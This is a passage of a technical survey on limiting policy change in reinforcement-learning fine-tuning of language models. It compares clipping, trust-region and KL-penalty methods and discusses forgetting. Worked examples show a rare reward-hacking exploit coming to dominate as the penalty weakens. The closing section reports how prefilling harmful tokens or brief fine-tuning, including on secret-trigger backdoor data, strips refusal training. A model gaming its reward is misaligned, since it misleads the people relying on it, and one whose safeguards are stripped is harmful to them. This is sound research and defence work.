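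They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to ignore a token in a below-average response once the token's probability had fallen by more than 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. At most 0.5% of updates involved tokens past the 0.5 threshold, which suggests that a few drastic reductions in the probability of common tokens caused most of the damage.

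The larger comparison consisted of five experiments that trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, on about 13,000 mathematics problems. The researchers tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging over 32 attempts at each question. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clip limit and finished with a higher score in all five. Clipped GRPO collapsed in one experiment, and CISPO, a method that keeps every token's gradient, collapsed in another. DPPO also did better than GRPO with a learned reward model, raising a 4-billion-parameter chat model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 59% to 81%, compared with 77% for GRPO. The DPPO figure comes from step 150 of the run described in the previous section.

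These experiments support only half of the argument about ratios. In four of the five large experiments, the total-variation version of DPPO used a threshold of 0.20. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19, so it would pass that test too, and the table shows that the threshold is never stricter than clipping for tokens whose probability is falling. Stricter control of common tokens therefore can't explain why this version beat GRPO. The more likely reason is that it let the probabilities of rare tokens change more.

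### When two engines disagree about the same model

All of these rules compare the new policy with the "old" one, but in practice two policies could count as the old one. Developers generate responses with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with different software, such as Megatron. The two programs can compute different probabilities for the same response, even with identical weights.

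Li and colleagues trace this to the order of additions, which affects the result because computers round after each operation. If a machine rounds every sum to two decimals, then (1 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. The two engines split up their sums differently and may also store numbers at different precision. Each error is tiny, but the errors accumulate over the thousands of tokens in a response.

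Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, can turn a tiny error into a large one. If two sub-networks are almost tied for selection, a rounding difference can decide which one the model uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which one engine assigns a token a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.001. If the sampling engine is the one that assigns 0.001, the ratio is 900 before any training. If that token belongs to a below-average response, PPO uses the unclipped value, as in the last row of the first table, and multiplies the token's gradient by 900. This rule is meant to correct a policy that has moved the wrong way, but it applies here even though the policy hasn't moved.

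When samples are reused, the policy itself changes after generating them, which adds to the mismatch from numerical error. *DAPO* makes 16 updates with each batch, so the policy has already changed 15 times before the last one. Some systems also generate and train in parallel, so the samples are out of date even at the first update. *TROLL* reports that clipping performed clearly worse in experiments with larger batches, and therefore older samples.

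Many open-source implementations avoid the initial discrepancy by having the training engine recompute the old probabilities. Ratios then start at exactly 1, but the limit is measured from a policy other than the one that generated the text. Qi and colleagues found that a clipping method of this kind collapsed in their 1,460-problem test. DPPO, which had been stable, also collapsed when they made the same change to it. They estimate that using the sampling engine's own probabilities instead reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%.

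### Other ways to limit the step

Researchers have changed the quantity that the rule limits, the response to a violation, or both.

| Method | What it limits | What happens past the limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Ratio of the sampled token | Token's gradient drops out | Rare tokens grow slowly |
| Clip-Higher | The same, with a higher upper limit | Token's gradient drops out | Rare tokens still grow slowly |
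| CISPO | Weight of each token's gradient | Gradient stays, at the capped weight | No limit on the policy |
| GSPO | Average ratio over the response | Response's gradient drops out | One large change can disappear in the average |
| DPPO | Estimated divergence at the token | Token's gradient drops out | Can miss changes among other tokens |
| DRPO | Change in the sampled token's probability | Gradient reverses | Can miss changes among other tokens |
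| TROLL | KL divergence at the token | Training uses probabilities pulled back to the limit | Extra computation for each violation |
| Trust Region Masking | Largest or average KL divergence in the response | Whole response drops out | Discards long responses more often |

*DAPO* introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The change is small in absolute terms, since the limit for a token with probability 0.01 rises from 0.012 to 0.0128. Clip-Higher was meant to prevent *entropy collapse*, in which a model's responses to a prompt become nearly identical. Adding it to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, a small part of the full recipe's gain from 30% to 50%.

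CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, goes further and never drops a gradient, only capping the ratio by which it multiplies each one. Qi and colleagues, who set the cap at 3 or 5, found it generally less stable than DPPO. In the small test, capping the ratio was worse than not capping it. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens. These results come from the developers of a competing method, though.

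**Ratios for whole responses.** Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the response and clips that mean. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it also hides large changes to single tokens. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the mean is only 1.005. In *TROLL*'s experiments, GSPO with clipping broke down on an 8-billion-parameter model, ending with a success rate of zero, and reached only 9% on a 7-billion-parameter one. These failures may be due to the settings as much as the method, because averaged ratios stay so close to 1 that the result must depend heavily on the clip range.

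TROLL, which uses projection, comes closest to imposing an actual limit. When KL(new ‖ old) at a token exceeds the bound, TROLL replaces the new distribution with the nearest one that satisfies the bound, and trains with that. This replacement is a weighted geometric average of the old and new probabilities. With a bound of 0.05 nats, an update from 50/50 to 80/20 would become roughly 66/34. The gradient passes through this calculation, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to learning.

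Even in TROLL, the limit applies only to the corrected probabilities, and the network's own output could still exceed it by any amount. TROLL therefore adds a second term to the objective that pulls the network towards the corrected version. To save memory, it keeps only the most likely tokens, and 5 to 10 of them usually cover 99.999% of the probability. The overhead depends on vocabulary size, so it matters less for larger models.

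On held-out mathematics problems, replacing clipping with the projection changed the success rates of the 8-billion-parameter model as follows:

| Training method | With clipping | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Dr. GRPO (a variant without GRPO's bias towards long answers) | 65.3% | 67.4% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% |

TROLL's gains over clipping on programming tasks were 7 to 18 percentage points. The two rules affected about the same number of tokens, so restraining more tokens doesn't explain TROLL's advantage. There were exceptions, such as Dr. GRPO, which did marginally better with clipping on a broader set of mathematics tests. The experiments didn't include mixture-of-experts models or any model above 14 billion parameters.

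**Dropping whole responses.** Li and colleagues object to any method that only drops single tokens. Removing a token's gradient doesn't bring the two policies any closer together, and the rest of the response is still a sample from the wrong distribution. Their Trust Region Masking discards the whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, or if the average does.

In tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, both versions kept training stable, while PPO's clipping made training less stable than no clipping did. Thresholds of 0.1 nats for the maximum and 0.002 for the average each failed alone but worked together. The method's weakness is that it is more likely to discard longer responses. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, the method discards about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct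 for length.

They also present the method as restoring the guarantee of improvement. But the guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the policy could reach, so it doesn't apply if there are any responses to discard. As they acknowledge, masking then serves as a check on that condition and a filter for unreliable gradients. They suggest monitoring whether at least 70% of responses remain after masking.

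**Smooth regularisation.** DPPO switches a token's gradient from full strength to nothing at the threshold. Yao and colleagues (June 2026) replace the switch with a sliding weight in Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). For an update that moves a token away from its old probability, the weight is

$$1 - \frac{|\text{new}(y_t \mid s_t) - \text{old}(y_t \mid s_t)|}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, a token whose probability has moved by 0.1 is updated at half strength. At 0.2 the update is zero, and at 0.3 it is reversed at half strength. For updates that move a token back towards its old probability, the minus sign in the weight becomes a plus, which makes the update stronger. An earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization, applied the same rule to probability ratios, but its weights can become enormous for rare tokens.

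DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings, which used models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. GRPO and the ratio-based smooth method often collapsed when the engines used 8-bit numbers, which increase the mismatch. DPPO was stable on the 30-billion-parameter model but often slower and less accurate than DRPO.

These results are hard to interpret because Yao and colleagues report a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO, but no probability can change by more than 1. With a threshold of 12.5, the weight would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and the push back would never occur. The figure may instead be the coefficient of the penalty, $1/(2\delta)$, which would make the threshold 0.04. The experiments test the mechanism that the paper describes only if 12.5 is the coefficient.

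### What a strict limit costs

A limit on ratios most slows the increase of behaviour that is rare at first, including behaviour worth learning. Suppose that each round raises a token's probability as far as the limit allows. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes 22 rounds under ordinary clipping, 16 with Clip-Higher, and 4 if the limit is instead a change of 0.15 in probability. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 47, 35 and 4 rounds.

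When Qi and colleagues switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. They also list the tokens that PPO clips most often, among them digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", and conclude that clipping blocks updates to the tokens used in reasoning. This second argument is weaker because the lists rank tokens by raw count and also include "the" and the comma, so they may partly reflect which tokens are frequent in mathematical text.

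Papers disagree about which side of the range to loosen. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit alone because, it argues, loosening it would drive the probabilities of some tokens to zero and reduce variety. Qi and colleagues found that removing only the upper limit for rare tokens barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower one made early learning much faster, but performance later fell as entropy collapsed, which is consistent with *DAPO*'s argument. They got the best results by removing both limits.

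Not every training run needs a limit. Yao and colleagues found that training without one did well in some of their six settings, sometimes better than clipping, but deteriorated in three, with accuracy falling from 25% to 17% in one of those. *TROLL* varied the strictness of its KL bound and found that a tighter bound slowed learning without lowering the final success rate, while a looser one led to a worse result. So the case against strict limits is strong for ratio clipping of rare tokens but much weaker for limits on divergence, since the tighter bound in that experiment only slowed learning.

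However, letting rare tokens grow faster can also speed up the learning of exploits. A rule that lets a useful token's probability rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 in four rounds lets the probability of an exploit's first token rise just as quickly.

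## What does a penalty for leaving the reference model do?

Unlike the step limits above, a KL penalty measures change from a fixed reference model, so it affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. The exact formula for the end point implies that the penalty keeps a rare, high-scoring behaviour rare only while beta, the penalty's weight, is large enough relative to the differences in reward.

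### The policy with the highest penalised reward

Take one prompt, and write $R(y)$ for the proxy reward of a response $y$. With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{policy}}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}).$$

Since $R(y) = \beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective is then

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{policy}}\left[\ln \frac{\text{policy}(y)}{\text{reference}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

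This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\text{best}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\text{reference}(y)\;e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{best})$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy is identical to $\text{best}$, which is therefore the optimum.

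$Z$ cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so their odds at the optimum are their odds under the reference model times $e^{(R_1 - R_2)/\beta}$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to show how extreme the optimum is at common settings. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a beta of 0.001, the higher-reward response is about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other at the optimum. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which training moves the model, not the result of a particular run.

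### A rare exploit among three answers

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% and an exploit 1%, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With a beta of 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 20.1, then rescales them so they sum to 1.

| Beta | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
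| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | 4.51 |

Halving beta from 1 to 0.5 turns the exploit from the least common answer into the most common one, even though every number here changes smoothly with beta. This happens because halving beta squares the factor $e^{(R_1 - R_2)/\beta}$. GX-Chen and colleagues give a formula for the beta at which two answers are equally common, which is the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For the exploit and the good answer, that is $2/\ln 29$, or about 0.59.

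If the exploit is worthless and a good answer has a true reward of 1, the average true reward equals the share of good answers. As beta decreases, this share peaks at 47% when beta is about 0.84 and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Inspecting samples at a safer setting gives little warning of this. At a beta of 2, someone who reads 20 answers has an almost even chance of seeing no exploit.

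The exploit takes over in this example because it scores higher than the good answer. A verifier that only accepts or rejects would give both a reward of 1, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the odds between responses with equal rewards stay the same as in the reference model at any beta. With a small beta, good answers would make up about 97% of responses and the exploit about 3%. This protection depends on the model being able to solve the problem honestly. If only the exploit passes the verifier, a beta of 0.1 is enough to raise its share from 1% to over 99%.

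GX-Chen and colleagues regard the fixed odds as a defect because rare correct answers stay rare. Their remedy adjusts the rewards above a threshold so that all high-scoring responses become equally probable. It improved both quality and variety in their experiments with language models and chemical models. But it would also make an accepted exploit more probable, raising it from 3% to 50% in the verifier example.

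### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence and the optimal policy is the posterior, so beta determines how much a unit of reward counts as evidence. The prior odds of the exploit against the good answer are 1 to 29. With a beta of 1, the evidence multiplies these odds by 7.4, to about 1 to 4. With a beta of 0.5, it multiplies them by 55, to almost 2 to 1.

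On this view, the penalty matters even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Without it, Korbak and colleagues argue, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response. The penalty makes a distribution of responses the target instead, and they credit it with preserving the original model's variety and fluency. But GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that when beta is small, the optimum can be nearly as concentrated as it would be without a penalty.

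The Bayesian reading also distinguishes training towards the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target. The exploit in the example is a fault in the target, because its reward of 3 is false evidence. A better training algorithm would only bring the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

Replacing the reference model during training weakens the penalty, because each round applies the same reward again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that $k$ rounds of training to the optimum with penalty coefficient $\beta$, each using the previous result as its reference, give the same model as one round with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/k$.

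Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. It doesn't explain why the reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and it offers little help in choosing beta.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

No computer could sum over every possible response, so algorithms estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy has just generated. For a sampled token $y_t$, let

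$$q_t = \frac{\text{reference}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\text{policy}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The two most common estimators are

$$\mathrm{K1} = -\ln q_t, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = q_t - 1 - \ln q_t.$$

K1 is the log-ratio estimate from the first section. It is correct on average, but single values are very noisy, and many are negative even though the divergence cannot be. According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, even the average over a set of samples can be negative.

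Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, derived K3 by adding $q_t - 1$ to K1. The average of $q_t$ under the policy is 1, so the addition doesn't change the expected value. It cancels much of the noise, and it makes every estimate zero or positive, because $\ln q_t$ never exceeds $q_t - 1$. Schulman tried both on two bell curves with a divergence of 0.005 nats. K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value, and K3's was 1.4 times. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, the two were much closer, at 2 and 1.7 times.

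Suppose, as in the first section, that the reference gives A and B half the time each, and the policy now gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. K1 is 0.47 if the policy samples A and −0.92 if it samples B. K3 is 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.193 nats, the correct value.

### Why a correct estimate can push the wrong way

Training needs the *gradient* of the divergence, which specifies how each weight should change to reduce it. An estimator with the right average doesn't necessarily supply the right gradient. The expected value of an estimate $k$ depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy's probabilities appear in the formula for $k$ and also determine which tokens come up as samples. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

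$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla \ln \text{policy}(y)\big].$$

Developers add the estimate in one of two places, and each supplies only one of these parts.

- **In the reward.** The algorithm treats the estimate as a plain number and subtracts beta times that number from the score. This produces the second part. Early RLHF with PPO worked this way, using K1.
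- **In the loss.** The loss is the function that the training software differentiates to find the weight changes. If the estimate goes there, the software differentiates $k$ itself and produces the first part. GRPO made this popular, using K3.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences and found the problem in widely used open-source software. For K1, the first part is zero on average, so putting K1 in the loss does not restrain the policy. In the example, the weight $w$ again decides between A and B. Raising $w$ increases the logarithm of A's probability at a rate of 0.2 and decreases that of B's at a rate of 0.8. The policy samples A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. K1 in the loss therefore adds only random noise to the gradient, and this noise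 grows with beta. In the reward, by contrast, K1 gives exactly the right gradient, because the part it leaves out averages zero.

K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but it produces the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the opposite direction from the one intended. Tang and Munos note that this has a different optimum, in which the probability of a response is

$$\frac{\beta\;\text{reference}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

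where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three answers above and a beta of 1, this optimum gives the ordinary answer 23%, the good one 14% and the exploit 62%. With the intended penalty the exploit gets only 12%. The reversed divergence charges little for making a rare answer common.

The difference between using K3 in the loss and using a correct gradient matters less while the policy stays close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a beta of 0.001, the two methods gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They also trained the smaller model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The divergence was large at the start of that training, and K3 in the loss made little progress.

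Putting K3 in the reward is worse. It gives B a penalty of 0.58 and A a penalty of 0.10, so the algorithm makes B even rarer, although the policy would have to produce B more often to return to 50/50. K1 correctly gives B a negative penalty, which acts as a bonus. If B's probability fell to 0.1%, K3 would give each B a penalty of 493, and training would depend on a few enormous values. For a single decision, the expected gradient of the K3 penalty is the gradient of the difference KL(policy ‖ reference) − KL(reference ‖ policy). The second term has no upper limit, so the policy can lower this difference indefinitely by abandoning an answer that the reference often gives.

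One further error affects long responses, and another affects reused samples. Tang and Munos show that a loss calculated token by token leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. In their imitation experiment, gradients that included this effect reduced the divergence faster. If an older policy generated the samples, each term of the penalty must also be weighted by the token's probability ratio, as in PPO. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that GRPO does not apply this weight to its penalty.

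### Testing the four configurations

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations of estimator and position. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with an answer key, always using fresh samples, with beta set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The second column below gives the slope of each penalty at 80/20 in the example with A and B. A positive number means a pull back towards the reference.

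| Estimator and position | Slope in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.22 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | +0.30 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |

With K1 in the loss, training Llama was unstable at every beta except 0.1. Training Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's accounts of the values in between conflict. Where training was stable, the results resembled those without any penalty, as expected, because the gradient of K1 in the loss averages zero. K3 in the reward failed for both models at every beta.

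Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology. K1 in the reward did better on all of them. With a beta of 0.05, its average relative advantage over K3 in the loss was:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16% | 4% |

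The researchers attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. In support of this, K3 also beat the usual GRPO arrangement when they put it in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. But the same beta may not restrain the model equally in each arrangement. K3 in the loss pulls harder in the example above, and a larger beta made accuracy worse in these experiments, so part of the gap could come from the penalty's strength instead of its bias. Comparing the arrangements at equal divergence would help to separate the two. The researchers did measure divergence and entropy during training, and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

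On another task, predicting the inputs and outputs of code, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best with no penalty. These experiments provide little evidence about gaming, because the reward came from checking the model's answers against known ones.

The penalty was more useful when samples were out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while generation and training ran in parallel. They let samples be up to about 5, 10 or 20 updates old, a limit called the asynchrony level. With a beta of only 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable. Training was unstable with K1 in the loss, with K3 in the reward, and without a penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at asynchrony level 10. All four gradients are biased for old samples, so this finding is experimental and has no matching theorem. A plausible explanation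 is that pulling the policy towards the fixed reference model also slows its movement away from the version that generated the samples.

### Choosing beta

Beta is measured in units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes this scale from prompt to prompt. If 1 of 16 responses is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the reward term becomes about four times as large while a penalty in the loss stays the same, as if beta were a quarter of its nominal value.

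The scale of the reward also determines how far a policy can drift under a given penalty. If a policy has a higher penalised reward than the reference model, its gain in reward must exceed its penalty, which is beta times its divergence. Its divergence is therefore less than the gain divided by beta. For rewards between 0 and 1, a beta of 0.05 allows a divergence of up to 20 nats per response, and a beta of 0.001 allows up to 1,000, which rules out hardly any change in behaviour.

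The adaptive method of Ziegler and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, starts from the desired divergence instead. After each batch it updates beta by

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

If the divergence is 20% or more above the target, beta grows by 2% per batch. At that rate beta takes about 35 batches to double, so noise has little effect on it, but it also responds slowly if the policy suddenly starts doing something that earns more reward.

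In *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on post-training, Lambert says practitioners have since returned to small fixed values for the penalty, such as the 0.05 in the open-source package Open Instruct, and often use no penalty at all when a verifier supplies the reward. The developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omitted the penalty. Lambert and colleagues also omitted it in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert thinks the main problem for agents that act over many turns is drift from the policy that generated the samples, which calls for the step limits described in the previous section.

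### A penalty compared with a hard budget

A developer could instead maximise the proxy reward under a strict limit on divergence from the reference. If the rewards are fixed, each binding limit gives the same optimal policy as a penalty with some value of beta. In the three-answer example, a limit of 0.30 nats gives the same policy as a beta of 1.

They come apart when the rewards change. Suppose the exploit turns out to score 6 instead of 3:

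| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, beta of 1 | 13% | 14% | 73% | 2.82 |
| Budget of 0.30 nats | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.30 |

A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of drift. With a budget of 0.30 nats, the exploit's frequency could never exceed about 16%, no matter how highly it scored, because making it more common would go over the budget.

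The budget has the opposite weakness when rewards are small. If the three rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.03, a penalty with a beta of 1 would leave the policy almost where it started. The result under a budget doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so the policy would still move to 41%, 47% and 12%, even if such tiny differences were only noise in the reward model.

The adaptive method lies between the two. Its target acts as a limit over many batches, but the policy can exceed it until beta has adjusted.

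## Does staying close keep a model's earlier abilities and its safety training?

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens in both reinforcement learning and *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), where a model learns to reproduce example responses and has no reward to game. Models that stay close to their starting point usually forget less, and limits on divergence have also helped to preserve safety training. But most of the experiments behind these findings measured or limited divergence only on the training prompts, and a model that changes little on those may still change a lot on others.

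### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, rewarding only success, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost much more. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses elsewhere.

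To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers turned to a network small enough to train fully. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so many different policies could reach 100% accuracy. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to each candidate predictor, with these results:

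| Predictor | Share of the variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(new ‖ old) on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation on the new task | 80% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Size of the weight changes | 34–58% |

The same curve fitted both training methods. In the language models, KL(old ‖ new), where "old" is the model before fine-tuning, explained 71% of the variation.

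Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence directly to test whether it causes forgetting, since the correlation alone doesn't show this. For the digit task, they calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network's own probabilities. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the model's final behavior than on the algorithm used to train it.

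### Why training on a model's own outputs keeps it close

Suppose a network is shown an image of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. The original network answers "4" 50% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and makes the correct ones more common. If "4" and "2" keep their relative odds, the network ends up answering "4" 83% of the time and "2" 17% of the time. KL(new ‖ old) is then 0.51 nats, the minimum for any policy that always gives an even digit. A network trained by SFT to always answer "2" would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be 2.3 nats.

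Under simplifying assumptions, including rewards of 0 or 1 and a convex set of possible policies, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the old one, as measured by KL(new ‖ old). However, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), which the proof does not cover.

Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, also learns from wrong answers, which could have explained the result instead. The researchers tested this on the science questions with four methods. Two trained on the model's own responses and two on fixed responses from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers. Both methods trained on the model's own responses stayed closer to the original model and forgot less, so learning from wrong answers was not the main cause.

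### Replications and weaker correlations

Later experiments also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model furthest from its starting point and damaged its general reasoning most, while GRPO largely preserved that ability. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks through reinforcement learning, but forgot a great deal with SFT.

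The evidence that KL predicts forgetting is more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(old ‖ new) and losses on other tasks, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset a larger divergence went with more forgetting, but on biomedical questions it often went with less. Each correlation in that paper came from only six data points, so they are weak evidence either way. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that output KL alone did not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

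*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why a penalty needs the right target. It treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. In this theory, SFT on new examples alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero. If 10% of the examples are old, the optimal model keeps a 10% share of old behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL objective preserves the old behaviour if the target distribution explicitly includes it.

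### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Fine-tuning can erase a model's safety training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced part of the problem to safety training mainly affecting the first few tokens of a response. They studied Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. On a benchmark of harmful requests, 96% of the Llama chat model's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Llama's underlying pretrained model answered harmfully 69% of the time, but only 2% when the researchers began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they began the chat model's response with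 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time.

This makes the safety training easy to remove. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% in six gradient steps, and the first few tokens changed most. The researchers therefore proposed a constraint that is strictest at those positions. It multiplies the usual SFT gradient at each token by

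$$\frac{2}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\text{new}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\text{original}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)^{\beta_t}}.$$

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the training token becomes more probable than it was in the original model. The setting $\beta_t$ works like beta in a KL penalty, but varies with position. It is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, the factor is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Like ratio clipping, the rule weakens the push towards a change but doesn't limit how large the change can be.

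Before fine-tuning, both chat models answered fewer than 2% of the harmful requests harmfully. The table shows the rates afterwards:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, ordinary SFT | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
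| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

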